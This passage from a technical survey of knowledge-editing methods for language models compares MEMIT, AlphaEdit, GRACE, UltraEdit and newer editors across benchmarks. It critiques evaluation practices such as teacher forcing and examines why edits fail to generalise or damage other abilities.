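After 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J in one batch, MEMIT scored 98.9% for reliability and 88.6% for generalisation. Locality fell to 73.7%, from 83.5% in the unedited model. Fine-tuning scored 99.4% for reliability, but the resulting model wrote repetitive nonsense. MEMIT took 7.4 hours to make the edits, while MEND took 98 seconds but had almost no effect. Like ROME, MEMIT requires separate edits for a fact and its reverse.

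Before the first edit, the original procedure estimates C₀ by passing 44 million tokens through the model for every edited layer, which takes about 36 hours for GPT-J on one graphics processor. Gupta, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation*, showed that nearly all of this computation is unnecessary. The formula needs an invertible matrix, so the sample must contain about as many independent keys as a key has entries, which is 16,384 for GPT-J. Twice that number gave GPT-J results close to the original. Gupta and colleagues recommend ten times the minimum to be safe, which is still under 0.4% of the 44 million and takes only minutes. They tested single edits and batches, but not long sequences of edits.

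### AlphaEdit: protecting chosen keys

Facts change from week to week, so an operator would apply edits in successive batches. MEMIT disturbs old facts a little with every batch, and the disturbances add up. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tried to prevent them in *AlphaEdit*. If K₀ holds the keys to protect, and the change Δ to the weights W satisfies ΔK₀ = 0, then (W + Δ)K₀ = WK₀, so the layer's output for those keys does not change. Such changes are said to lie in the null space of K₀.

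To find them, Fang and colleagues collect keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia and compute K₀K₀ᵀ. The eigenvectors of this matrix are a set of directions at right angles to one another, and each eigenvalue measures how heavily the keys use that direction. AlphaEdit discards the directions in use and builds a projection matrix P from the others. Multiplying any change by P removes the part that would affect the protected keys. The full update is

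Δ = RK₁ᵀP(KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

where Kₚ holds the keys of earlier edits, which also need protection. The identity matrix I comes from a regularising term that keeps the change small.

In the two-neuron layer, protecting the common key (1, 0) gives P = [[0, 0], [0, 1]]. Without the regularising term, the edited matrix is W' = [[1, 2], [0, 1]]. It returns the intended (3, 1) for k* and the original (1, 0) for the protected key. With AlphaEdit, the whole side effect falls on the unprotected rare key, whose output shifts by 2, compared with 1.6 under ROME. The regularising term would reduce this shift, but it would also leave the edit half made, returning (2, 1) for k*.

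In real models, the sampled keys use every direction at least slightly. ROME requires this because it has to invert C, but it leaves the null space empty. AlphaEdit therefore treats eigenvalues below 0.01 as zero. This makes the protection approximate for the 100,000 sampled facts, and the proof does not cover any other facts.

Fang and colleagues tested AlphaEdit on 2,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100. On Llama 3 8B, it scored 98.9% on reliability and 94.2% on generalisation, while MEMIT scored about 65% on both. AlphaEdit's locality was 67.9%, better than MEMIT's 51.6% but well below the unedited model's 89.5%, so the projection did not keep the edits from affecting closely related subjects. On GPT-J, MEMIT already scored 98.6% on reliability, and AlphaEdit's main advantage was in locality, where it scored 75.5% against MEMIT's 63.6%.

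Suresh and Hariharan (2026) obtained nearly the same three scores at 2,000 edits in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*. At 5,000 edits, reliability fell to between 48% and 49% on all four models they tested, again about the level of chance. On GPT-J, it was back at 97.8% after 10,000 edits, and they could not tell whether the model had recovered or the test had given a false result.

They also found that AlphaEdit does not suit the design of Gemma 2, where it reached only 45% after 2,000 edits. Gemma 2 rescales the output of each feed-forward block before adding it to the token's state, so the value that the editor wrote into W is probably not the value that gets added. AlphaEdit failed on Phi-3 too, but that result is harder to interpret because Phi-3's results on the test were near random even before any edit.

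### Keeping the edits outside the original weights

Another group of methods leaves the original weights unchanged and stores new facts in an added component. The system has to detect when a prompt concerns one of those facts. SERAC, from 2022, sends such prompts through a separate set of parameters. It was demonstrated with up to 75 edits, more than earlier methods had handled.

GRACE adds a lookup table, or codebook, to one layer. Each entry pairs an internal state, recorded when the model processed the edit prompt, with a replacement output. When a later prompt produces a state within a set distance of a stored one, GRACE substitutes the replacement. Otherwise the model runs exactly as before.

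In *Navigating the Dual Facets*, Lin, Beigi and colleagues (2024) applied 100 edits in a row to Llama 2 7B. With GRACE, the model gave the new answer to 99.8% of the edit prompts, and its scores on eight tests of general ability did not change. With ROME it gave the new answer to 52.3% of the prompts, and with MEND to none. But with GRACE the model answered only 30.2% of reworded questions correctly. A model edited to answer "Who is the CEO of Apple?" could miss "Who leads Apple as CEO?", because the second question produces a state too far from the stored one. Allowing a larger distance would catch more rewordings, but according to Lin and colleagues it would also damage the model's general abilities.

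WISE, another 2024 method, copies the W of one layer and makes all edits in the copy. For each prompt, it compares activations to decide whether to use the copy or the original. To stop edits from overwriting one another, it trains groups of them in different random subsets of the copy's weights and later merges the results. On Llama 3 8B, after 20,000 zsRE edits, Gu and colleagues measured 40.9% reliability and 40.3% generalisation. Because the two scores are almost equal, WISE seems to have solved GRACE's problem with rewordings, but most of the edits failed. The model's general abilities held up fairly well.

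These methods are the least likely to harm what the model already does. But they need extra computation for every prompt, and a codebook like GRACE's grows with each edit. The old fact also stays in the original weights, so a prompt that the lookup misses can still bring it out.

### UltraEdit and two million edits

UltraEdit, which Gu and colleagues published in 2025 and revised in 2026, combines MEND's use of gradients with a formula like MEMIT's. It has no editor to train, and it needs neither a marked subject nor an added memory. For each batch of edits, and for each weight matrix it is allowed to change, it works as follows:

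1. Run the model on the question and its new answer, and record the hidden state h at the position of the answer.
2. Run the calculation backwards to get the gradient g, which shows how the matrix's output would have to change to make the new answer more likely.
3. Join h and g into one long vector, and update a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of all such vectors since the first edit.
4. Subtract μ from the vector and divide by σ. Split the result into a normalised state h̃ and a normalised gradient g̃.
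5. Compute the desired shift v = −η‖h̃‖²g̃, where η is a small constant (0.000001 in the experiments). Edits with a larger normalised state get a larger shift.
6. Stack the states h as the rows of a matrix H and the shifts v as the rows of V, and add Δ = (HᵀH + I)⁻¹HᵀV to the weights.

The last step is MEMIT's formula in transposed form, with the identity matrix I in place of C₀ and the shifts V in place of the gaps R. Because UltraEdit doesn't use C₀, it needs no Wikipedia sample. It also needs only one backward pass, whereas ROME and MEMIT run gradient descent for every fact. Gu and colleagues report that UltraEdit is more than seven times as fast as the previous best method and can edit a 7-billion-weight model on a consumer graphics card with 24 GB of memory.

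Gu and colleagues argue that C₀ is unnecessary because the normalisation makes the covariance of the old keys close to the identity matrix. The argument has gaps, because dividing each entry by its own standard deviation evens out the entries' sizes but leaves the correlations between them, and the formula in step 6 uses the states from before normalisation. The experiments are more convincing. With 20,000 zsRE edits, reliability averaged 84.5% across three models. It dropped to 36.2% without normalisation, and to 1.1% when the researchers stopped updating μ and σ as the edits went on.

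The UltraEdit paper also introduced UltraEditBench, a larger test set of just over 2 million edits, with facts from Wikidata and questions written by GPT-4o-mini. After all 2 million edits, UltraEdit's reliability was between 80.7% and 83.5% on four models with 6 to 8 billion weights, and its generalisation was between 75.8% and 79.1%. No earlier method in the comparison went beyond 20,000 edits on this benchmark, and by then AlphaEdit had fallen to 22% or lower on every model. After 20,000 zsRE edits to Llama 3, however, UltraEdit scored 90.1% for reliability, slightly below the 91.3% of RLEdit, a learned editor trained on long sequences of edits.

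UltraEditBench's locality score measures how often the model answers unrelated questions correctly. On Llama 3, it rose from 27% before editing to 78% after 2 million edits. This is a poor result if locality means that unrelated answers stay the same, because about half of them must have changed from wrong to right. Perhaps the edits taught the model the benchmark's short-answer style along with the facts.

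Scores also depend heavily on how the answers are graded. The figures above come from comparing the model's top prediction with the expected answer. Gu and colleagues also had another language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, grade the answers to the zsRE questions. Under this grading, UltraEdit's reliability on Llama 3 fell from 90.1% to 52.9%, below the 58.5% that AlphaEdit received from the same grader. On Mistral 7B, UltraEdit's reliability fell from 85.3% to 24.5%. One reason may be that the grader rejects answers that the model repeats over and over.

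Because of the cost, Gu and colleagues used the grader only on zsRE, so the results at 2 million edits were scored only by matching predictions. After 20,000 edits with UltraEdit, the model's scores on four standard benchmarks of general abilities were close to the original model's. They did not test general abilities after 2 million edits, so it is unknown whether a model with that many edits can still reason or write a coherent page.

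## Do edits work outside their own benchmarks?

UltraEdit's scores dropped sharply when a language model graded the answers, and most other editing methods do no better when tests resemble ordinary use. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured an average success rate of 38.5% for six methods, compared with about 96% in earlier reports.

Their benchmark, QAEdit, has 19,249 questions from three existing collections: Natural Questions (queries that people typed into Google), TriviaQA (from trivia websites) and SimpleQA (short factual questions curated by OpenAI). Unlike CounterFact edits, QAEdit edits correct a model's mistakes. One question is "To whom was Grete Stern married?", with the answer Horacio Coppola. Yang and colleagues scored only questions the unedited model had got wrong.

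Yang and colleagues tested ROME, MEMIT, MEND, GRACE, WISE and FT-M, a form of fine-tuning that trains the model on every token of the new answer. They made each edit on a fresh copy of Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B or Llama 3 8B. The 38.5% is the average for Llama 2 alone, and the average over all three models is 38.9%. When they scored the same edits the way editing papers usually do, the average was 95.6%.

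The new questions explain little of the gap, because average reliability also fell on the older benchmarks, from 95.6% to 43.8% on zsRE and from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact.

### How the usual test inflates scores

One QAEdit question is "Who got the first Nobel Prize in physics?", and the answer is Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen. For simplicity, we treat each of the three names as one token.

In ordinary use, a model continues from its own words, so an early mistake affects everything after it. Editing papers often use teacher forcing instead, a technique borrowed from training. The tester feeds in the question together with the correct answer and checks the model's prediction at each position. Suppose the correct answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", but the edited model begins with "Wilhelm" and then predicts "Wien". Writing freely, it would answer "Wilhelm Wien", the name of a later physics laureate.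 Under teacher forcing, its third prediction follows the correct "Wilhelm Conrad", so it may well produce "Röntgen". Two of the three tokens would then match, and the model would score 67% even though it would give the wrong answer in ordinary use.

The usual test also cuts the output to the length of the correct answer. One edited model in the study answered the Nobel question correctly and then kept repeating the name, but its output counts as fully correct when cut after three words. In another case, the model gave the correct answer, "April 1st", and then continued with "ends at noon on April 2nd".

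Yang and colleagues used 3,000 QAEdit questions to measure how each part of the test affects the results of editing Llama 3. The table gives reliability in per cent, and each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Test | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual editing test | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 99.8 | 90.8 |
| An instruction precedes the question | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 41.2 | 83.8 |
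| The model continues from its own words | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 3.6 | 59.2 |
| A language model grades the answer | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 0.3 | 48.2 |
| The model decides when to stop | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 0.0 | 10.8 |

For every method except GRACE, the score fell most when the model had to stop generating on its own. GRACE lost most of its score when "Please answer the question" preceded the question, probably because this moved the model's internal state too far from the stored one.

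Some of the loss in the last row comes from models that gave the right answer but kept repeating it. The grader, GPT-4o-mini, had instructions to mark repeated answers as incorrect even if they were right. A user would find the repetition irritating but would still get the correct fact.

### A thousand edits in a row

Keeping a model up to date would require many edits to the same copy, so Yang and colleagues made 1,000 QAEdit corrections one after another. FT-M's reliability averaged 40.5%, ranging from 53.1% on Llama 2 to 22.9% on Llama 3. Yang and colleagues report an average of 9.3% for the other methods, but their detailed results show that this figure includes FT-M. Without FT-M, the average is about 2.8%, mostly from WISE. ROME, MEMIT and MEND scored 0.2% or less on every model.

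FT-M's lead overstates its usefulness, because it changed Llama 3's answers to almost all unrelated questions (its locality was 0.4%). GRACE had perfect locality, but models edited with it almost never gave the new answers.

Applying edits one at a time puts MEMIT at a disadvantage, because its developers designed it for large batches. On Llama 3, MEMIT did best when it made all 1,000 edits at once, but no combination of method and batch size that Yang and colleagues tried on that model reached 30%.

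### Negated and true-or-false questions

A model can also give the new answer without treating it as a fact. It may just have become more likely to say "English" whenever a certain name comes up. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested nine methods for this, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit. The researchers made 2,000 edits from each of four datasets, in batches of 100, to Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B.

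Liu and colleagues' main example is a CounterFact edit that changes the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. If the edit worked, the model should not complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English", but edited models usually did. Liu and colleagues also edited models with the statement that her mother language is *not* English. When asked what it was, these models still tended to answer "English".

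In another test, the model had to label statements such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English" as true or false. The table shows the results for AlphaEdit on Llama 3. The first three columns of scores give the percentage of cases in which the model produced the new answer exactly, and the last gives the percentage of statements it labeled true.

| Dataset | Ordinary edit and question | Ordinary edit, negated question | Negated edit, ordinary question | True or false |
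|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 95.6 | 73.1 | 83.0 | 76.5 |
| zsRE | 94.2 | 87.5 | 86.8 | 70.9 |
| MQuAKE | 91.4 | 53.4 | 73.2 | 33.5 |
| WikiCounterFact | 65.4 | 4.2 | 36.2 | 65.8 |

The second and third columns of scores should be near zero. Other methods gave similar results. On CounterFact with Llama 3, all nine methods produced the new answer for at least 95.6% of ordinary questions and for 66.9% to 76.7% of negated ones. Qwen2.5 did worse on the true-or-false questions, answering "true" for only 27.0% to 37.3% of the edited CounterFact statements.

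Liu and colleagues overstate their results when they write that every method collapses on every dataset. On WikiCounterFact, Llama 3 gave the new answer to at most 8.2% of negated questions, although it still assigned that answer a higher probability than the old one in more than three-quarters of cases. AlphaEdit's true-or-false score on the same dataset was no lower than its ordinary score. The true-or-false scoring also seems slightly unfair to the editing methods, because it left out statements that a model labelled true both before and after the edit but apparently kept those it labelled true before and false after.

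A larger gap is that Liu and colleagues report no negation scores for the unedited models, which may also have trouble with "not". In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave six ordinary models 648 pairs of prompts, such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" and its positive counterpart. Given two possible answers, Llama 3.1 8B preferred the right one for 95.2% of the positive prompts but only 50.5% of the negated ones, which is chance level. Adding "not" shifted the model's preference in the right direction in 97.4% of pairs, but attention in the later layers still promoted the familiar association. Blocking that attention raised the score on negated prompts to as much as 67.8%.

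An unedited Llama might therefore complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "French". If so, an edited model that says "English" is making the same mistake with the new fact, and the edit has worked rather well. The prompts in the two studies differ too much to show how often this happens. The true-or-false results are better evidence against the edits because those questions contain no negation.

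### The shortcut argument

Liu and colleagues explain these failures by comparing editing with adversarial attacks. In a well-known attack, adding faint noise to a photograph of a panda makes an image classifier label it a gibbon, although people still see a panda. The noise works because the network contains shortcuts, which are routes to an output that have nothing to do with what the picture shows.

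An editor looks for a small change to the weights that produces a chosen output, much as an attacker looks for the smallest change to the input that does so. The editor's formula specifies when the model should say "English", but it contains no examples of when the model shouldn't and doesn't require the change to work through the meaning of the sentence. Liu and colleagues therefore expect the search to settle on a shortcut from "Darrieux" to "English", and they conclude that precise editing and full understanding are conflicting goals.

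The design of the methods supports part of this argument. ROME and its successors act at the subject's last token. In the test sentences, the model processes "Darrieux" before "is" or "is not", so the edited layer returns the same value in both cases. Only later layers can take account of "not". But the same applies to facts the model learned in its original training, so this can't distinguish an edit from ordinary knowledge.

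The comparison with attacks also has limits, because the noise in the panda example is fitted to a single photograph, while many edits still work when the question is reworded. These edits therefore can't be tied to one exact string of words, even if the model can't use the new fact freely.

*One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) gives more direct evidence by looking inside models edited with ROME and MEMIT. The researchers trained a single mask, an on-off pattern over the edited weights, to undo edits. It reversed 80% of the edits it was trained on and more than 70% of those it wasn't. Applying the mask during editing cut the edit success rate from 98% to 38%. One mask should not have undone so many edits if each had rewritten its own fact. The mask worked by removing excessive attention in later layers, and the researchers conclude that ROME and MEMIT suppress the old fact instead of overwriting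 it.

### Is the weakness limited to locate-then-edit methods?

All nine methods in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* are locate-then-edit methods, which change weights in the layers thought to matter most for recalling a fact. Liu and colleagues deliberately left out retrieval, learned editors and added memories. Their results therefore can't justify conclusions about editing in general, but other studies have found similar problems with other types of editing.

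In *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared AlphaEdit with RLEdit, a learned editor, and with their own UltraEdit. They made 1,000 zsRE edits to Llama 3 8B, then tested it with multiple-choice questions that included both the old and new answers. One edited model correctly wrote that Superman belongs to the "DC Universe" but chose its old answer, "New Gods", when both were options.

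| Reliability on Llama 3 (%) | Unedited | AlphaEdit | RLEdit | UltraEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match with teacher forcing | 45.7 | 96.2 | 93.6 | 89.9 |
| Exact match without teacher forcing | 18.1 | 78.0 | 72.5 | 58.5 |
| Graded by a language model | 34.0 | 84.4 | 58.9 | 56.6 |
| Multiple choice | 33.7 | 79.4 | 41.9 | 37.3 |

AlphaEdit, the only locate-then-edit method of the three, performed best. With RLEdit and UltraEdit, the model chose the new answer only slightly more often than before editing. The tendency to repeat an answer without preferring it therefore also occurs with methods that are not locate-then-edit, and may be worse with them.

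Even AlphaEdit's edits were easy to override. When the prompt included a passage supporting the old answer, the model chose the new one only 5.9% of the time. An outdated web page could therefore bring the old fact back in a chatbot that searches the web. Gu and colleagues also replaced the 1,000 new answers with conflicting ones, then restored the first set. AlphaEdit's multiple-choice score fell from 79.4% after the first round to 56.8% after the restoration, which suggests the method may work poorly for facts that change repeatedly.

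Rizwan, Rosati and colleagues, in *Resolving Lexical Bias in Model Editing*, found that editors that add a component and leave the original weights unchanged often apply an edit to an irrelevant prompt because it shares words with the edited one. *Diagnosing Hidden Instabilities in Model Editing via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that models became less certain around the edited fact after single edits, both with least-squares methods such as ROME and with other weight-updating methods.

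The evidence shows that after several kinds of current edits, a model often gives the new answer without using the new fact as it uses its other knowledge. This doesn't mean that every small change to the weights must produce a shortcut.

### Newer methods under stricter tests

Some developers have responded to the Mirage study by adopting its type of test. *CrispEdit* (Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues, 2026) made 3,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, let the model write its answers freely and had a language model grade them.

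CrispEdit fine-tunes W₂ in five layers. At each training step, it removes the part of the change that would most affect the model's loss on Wikipedia text. AlphaEdit is designed to keep a layer's output fixed for the protected keys. Ikram and colleagues prove that, for a single layer, the exact form of AlphaEdit's rule is stricter than CrispEdit's. CrispEdit can also make changes that alter a layer's output without harming the model's predictions.

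The table gives reliability as a percentage, with and without a question-answering instruction in the prompt. The last column shows scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, after the zsRE edits.

| Method | zsRE, with | zsRE, without | CounterFact, with | CounterFact, without | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 2.1 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 73.5 |
| MEMIT | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
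| UltraEdit | 20.0 | 22.7 | 18.1 | 10.2 | 73.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 70.1 | 48.1 | 74.9 | 50.5 | 45.5 |
| CrispEdit | 80.5 | 57.4 | 79.4 | 38.4 | 76.0 |

CrispEdit is clearly better than the methods in the Mirage study, and it preserves the model's mathematical ability. But it still depends on the prompt. On CounterFact, its reliability halved without the instruction, and AlphaEdit did better there.

*EtCon* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces the failures to a mismatch between training and use. Editing methods usually adjust the weights under teacher forcing, where the model predicts each token from the correct preceding text, but in use the model has to continue from its own output. EtCon therefore adds a reinforcement learning stage after the fine-tuning that inserts the fact. The model writes several complete answers to each question about an edited fact, a reward function scores them, and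 training makes the better ones more likely.

Li and colleagues applied 1,000 QAEdit edits to Qwen2.5 7B one at a time. EtCon reached 75.1% reliability and 63.0% generalisation, while the next-best method in their comparison, FT-M, reached 14.6% reliability. EtCon's second stage, reinforcement learning, also helped other editors. On Llama 3 with zsRE edits, it raised FT-M from 16.6% to 62.9% and AlphaEdit from 18.7% to 50.4%. An unedited model gained only 2.4 points from this stage, so it was not simply teaching the answers. But the reward also favours short answers in a set format, so part of the improvement may come from models learning when to stop generating text.

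Three studies tested AlphaEdit's reliability on Llama 3 with zsRE edits, each using a language model as grader. Li and colleagues report 18.7%, Ikram and colleagues 70.1% and Gu and colleagues 84.4%. The studies differ in the number of edits, the prompts and the grading instructions, and Li and colleagues made their edits one at a time. A method's score therefore means little without the details of the test. Gu and colleagues also doubt the graders, because most correct answers in these datasets have fewer than five tokens, yet evaluators often let the model write up to 512, so the grader mostly reads text that isn't the answer.

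High reliability can also come with weaker generalisation. *ALOE* (2026) describes an editor that gave exactly the new answer on 95.5% to 99.9% of edited prompts, after as many as 1,301 edits, and hardly changed anything else. But it scored 21.7% to 47.2% on reworded prompts. Fine-tuning has improved as well. *Fine-Tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2026) reports a version that handles 100,000 edits and works on models with 72 billion weights.

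Models that reason in writing before they answer have more chances to revert to the old fact. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) describes an edited model that stated the new fact, retracted it and answered from its old knowledge. *CRANE* (2026) reports the same problem in models that reason about images. In one example, an edit relabelled a photograph of the Central Library of Mexico's national university, UNAM, as Brasenose College, Oxford. The edit succeeded when tested with teacher forcing, but the model contradicted it when reasoning freely. *CRANE* therefore counts an edit as successful only if the final answer is right and the written reasoning relies on the new fact.

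## Why does editing damage the rest of the model?

An edit can damage a model well beyond the fact it targets. Benz and colleagues used ROME to make GPT-2 XL complete "China is located on the continent of" with "Antarctica". After this single edit, the model's perplexity on a small set of texts rose about fiftyfold.

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. For N tokens it is

exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁))

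A model with a perplexity of 20 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. A fiftyfold rise would bring its perplexity to 1,000, and its text would no longer make sense.

### The small denominator

Benz and colleagues made two similar edits that did no such harm. One placed Sri Lanka south of Australia, and the other made Paris the capital of Germany. "Sri Lanka" is more than one token, and "Germany" came in the middle of its prompt. "China" is a single token and came at the start of its prompt, and researchers had already linked that combination to collapse in 2024.

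ROME's update divides by the number (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*. For harmless edits, this number and the size of the weight change are both around 10. For the China edit, the number was about a thousand times smaller than normal, which made the weight change about a thousand times larger.

The usual explanation is a mismatch in ROME's original code. The code computed C⁻¹k* from the averaged key, as intended, but then multiplied the result by a different key, taken from the prompt without a random prefix. The two keys are normally similar, but they can differ when the subject starts the prompt, because it then has no text before it and models like GPT-2 XL compute an unusual state for the first token.

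In the earlier two-neuron example, C⁻¹k* was (1/4, 1), and its dot product with k* = (1, 1) was 1.25. Replacing k* in that product with an unprefixed key of (0.64, −0.15) would give 0.16 − 0.15 = 0.01. With the numerator still (2, 0), L would grow from (1.6, 0) to (200, 0). The layer's output for the common key (1, 0) would then jump from (1, 0) to (51, 0), whereas the correct update moves it only to (1.4, 0).

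Two teams independently proposed a fix in 2024. One version, R-ROME, uses the averaged key in both places. When Benz and colleagues repeated the China edit with R-ROME, all their measurements returned to normal. This kind of collapse therefore seems to have been caused by a programming error rather than by a limit of editing.

### How small errors add up

R-ROME edits still have the ordinary side effects, and these accumulate. After T edits the weights are W + Δ₁ + … + Δ_T, so the output for an unrelated key k has shifted by (Δ₁ + … + Δ_T)k. If each edit shifts that output by 1% of its size and the shifts point in unrelated directions, they partly cancel, and the total grows with the square root of T, to about 32% after 1,000 edits. If the shifts all point the same way, the total is 1,000%. ROME and MEMIT also calculate later edits less accurately, because they keep using the C estimated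 from the original model after the weights have changed.

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, measured how many edits several methods can handle. They changed zsRE facts in Llama 3.1 8B one after another and let the model answer freely. Qwen2.5-72B graded the answers, and its grades matched those of human graders in 96% of 250 sampled cases. The table gives reliability in per cent.

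| Edits | 1 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 | Full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 83 | 83 | 83 | 83 | 84 | 80 | 74 | 69 |
| MEMIT | 79 | 74 | 73 | 75 | 73 | 71 | 0 | 0 |
| ROME | 80 | 73 | 43 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| MEND | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| WISE | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

MEMIT's score barely changed over the first 500 edits but was zero at 1,000, so accumulated edits seem to do little damage up to a point and then make the model fail completely. After 1,000 edits with ROME or MEMIT, the model had lost the edits and also got every unrelated question wrong. The earlier Mirage study found a similar collapse after 1,000 corrections.

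### A theory of fragile directions

Ren and colleagues propose a geometric explanation. They ran 100,000 web texts through a model and recorded the output of the feed-forward block in several layers. They then used singular value decomposition to find a set of perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the output varies along each. Each direction has a singular value σ that measures this variation, and for n texts the typical size of the output along that direction is σ/√n.

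If an edit shifts the output by c along that direction, the shift relative to the normal signal is

R = √n·|c| / σ

An R well below 1 means the shift is small compared with normal variation, while an R above 1 means the shift is larger than the original signal.

Layer 30 of Llama 3.1 8B has a largest singular value of about 4,922 and a smallest of 0.0000385. Dividing these by √n, which is about 316 for 100,000 texts, gives a typical signal of 15.6 in the strongest direction and 0.00000012 in the weakest. If an edit shifts the output by 0.01 in both directions, R, the ratio of the shift to the typical signal, is about 0.0006 in the strongest and about 82,000 in the weakest. If T equal edits all push the same way, R becomes T times as large.

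The argument rests on three assumptions:

1. **Dimensional collapse.** The output varies strongly in some directions and hardly at all in others.
2. **Small perturbation.** One edit changes the output so little that a linear approximation describes the change well.
3. **Local stability.** The directions themselves stay roughly the same over a short series of edits, so the original ones can still serve as axes.

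Ren and colleagues measured rapid drift in the weak directions, which contradicts the third assumption for those directions. They argue that the real damage may therefore be worse than the formula predicts.

"Collapse" is also a strong word for what they found. They report the effective rank, which estimates how many directions carry a meaningful share of the signal. At layer 5 of Llama 3.1 8B it was 3,249 out of 4,096, or 79%, and it stayed between 76% and 80% at the other layers they measured up to layer 25. It fell only near the end, to 50% at layer 30 and 25% at layer 31. ROME and MEMIT usually edit early layers, where most directions carry plenty of signal. This doesn't refute the theory, which requires only a few weak directions. But a large distortion in a few directions that carry almost no signal may not affect the model's behavior.

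R is defined by its formula, but the link between a high R and a damaged model needs evidence, and the measurements are puzzling. After one edit with ROME, MEMIT or AlphaEdit, R was above 1 in at least 4,093 of the 4,096 directions at every layer measured from 5 to 30. Taken literally, this means a single edit changed the output by more than its normal variation in almost every direction. The results were nearly the same for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained to reason in writing, even though it solved mathematics problems about as well after 100 AlphaEdit edits as before.

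Some of the measured change probably did not come from the edits. In Llama 3.1 8B, the three methods shifted the output by the same average amount, to two decimal places, at every measured layer from 10 to 30. At layer 31 the shift almost disappeared, although a large change at layer 30 should have carried over. The 2,000 strongest directions also appeared to recover from one edit to the next. On a scale where 1 means no change, they scored 0.003 after AlphaEdit's first edit, 0.940 after its second and 0.002 after its fourth. A mismatch between the texts used before and after editing could produce such patterns, but the published numbers aren't enough to determine the cause.

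The average values of R are also misleading. At layer 5, the average after one AlphaEdit edit was 339, but nearly all of that came from a single direction with an R of 1.38 million.

Ren and colleagues also found that, as the number of edits grew, higher R correlated strongly with lower reliability for MEMIT (a rank correlation of −0.96) and ROME (−0.86), but only weakly for AlphaEdit (−0.20). Both R and the number of failures tend to rise as edits accumulate, so they would correlate even if neither caused the other. Ren and colleagues call the theory a falsifiable hypothesis, and their tests of what edited models can do don't depend on it.

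### What edited models can still do

Those tests covered six models, nine methods that change or add weights, the codebook method GRACE and a retrieval system called SCR (Selective Contextual Reasoning). SCR stores each new fact as text, selects the entries relevant to a question and places them in the prompt. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B after all the zsRE edits, in per cent:

| Method | Reliability | Generalisation | Unrelated questions correct | Portability |
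|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 2.7 | 2.4 | 14.3 | 3.7 |
| ROME, MEMIT or MEND | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GRACE | 60.3 | 2.7 | 10.9 | 3.3 |
| AlphaEdit | 69.5 | 55.5 | 8.4 | 8.6 |
| SCR | 84.4 | 75.6 | 16.0 | 46.4 |

The fourth column, which Ren and colleagues call locality, measures how many answers were correct rather than how many stayed the same. The unedited model scored only 14.3%, so AlphaEdit's 8.4% is a drop of about two-fifths. AlphaEdit's results also depended heavily on the model and the method's settings. After the full series of edits, its reliability was almost zero on Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. On Llama 3.1 8B, lowering one regularisation constant from 10 to 1 cut reliability from 66.7% to 37.2%.

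SCR did best, but the comparison is uneven. Three members of Ren and colleagues' team developed SCR, and it lets the model read the new fact in its prompt, which is easier than recalling it. SCR also took about twice as long per question (1.75 seconds against 0.83 with 1,000 stored facts). However, it needed no editing time, while AlphaEdit took 14 seconds per fact.

A fairer test gave edited models the same retrieved text. Portability fell from 46.4% with SCR alone to 26.8% with SCR and the full set of AlphaEdit edits, while reliability stayed almost as high. The edits had apparently made the model worse at reasoning from text in its prompt. Models edited with ROME, MEMIT or MEND scored zero even with the retrieved text. MEMIT had already failed at 500 edits in this test, but scored 71% at 500 edits in the earlier table, so the number of edits at which a method fails is not fixed.

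A news event often changes several facts at once, and editing worked poorly in such cases. Ren and colleagues took event descriptions from a dataset called ELKEN and had GPT-4o split each into triples for the editing methods. After AlphaEdit had made all these edits, Llama 3.1 8B answered 14.2% of the questions about the events correctly, up from 7.1% before editing, but its accuracy on unrelated questions fell from 56.7% to 20.0%. With SCR, which used the original descriptions, accuracy was 53.0% on the event questions and 50.9% on the unrelated ones.

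Before editing, the reasoning model averaged 53.5% on five sets of mathematics problems, including two years of the AIME, an American competition for school students. Its average fell to 50.7% after 10 ROME edits and to zero after 100. MEND reduced it to zero within 10 edits. With AlphaEdit the average was 53.1% after 100 edits, which doesn't fit Ren and colleagues' conclusion that editing weights consistently damages core abilities.

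The edits themselves worked less often in this model. AlphaEdit reached 46% reliability on zsRE, compared with 69.5% on Llama 3.1 8B. The model's written reasoning shows how some edits failed. One edit moved the star Tau Herculis from the constellation Hercules to "Hornax". The model first wrote that Hornax was the Latin name for Hercules, then that it was the star, and answered "Hercules". Another edit changed the father of Eteocles, a figure from Greek myth, from Oedipus to Dagobert. The model first wrote "Dagobert?", then changed its answer to the Frankish king Clovis I.

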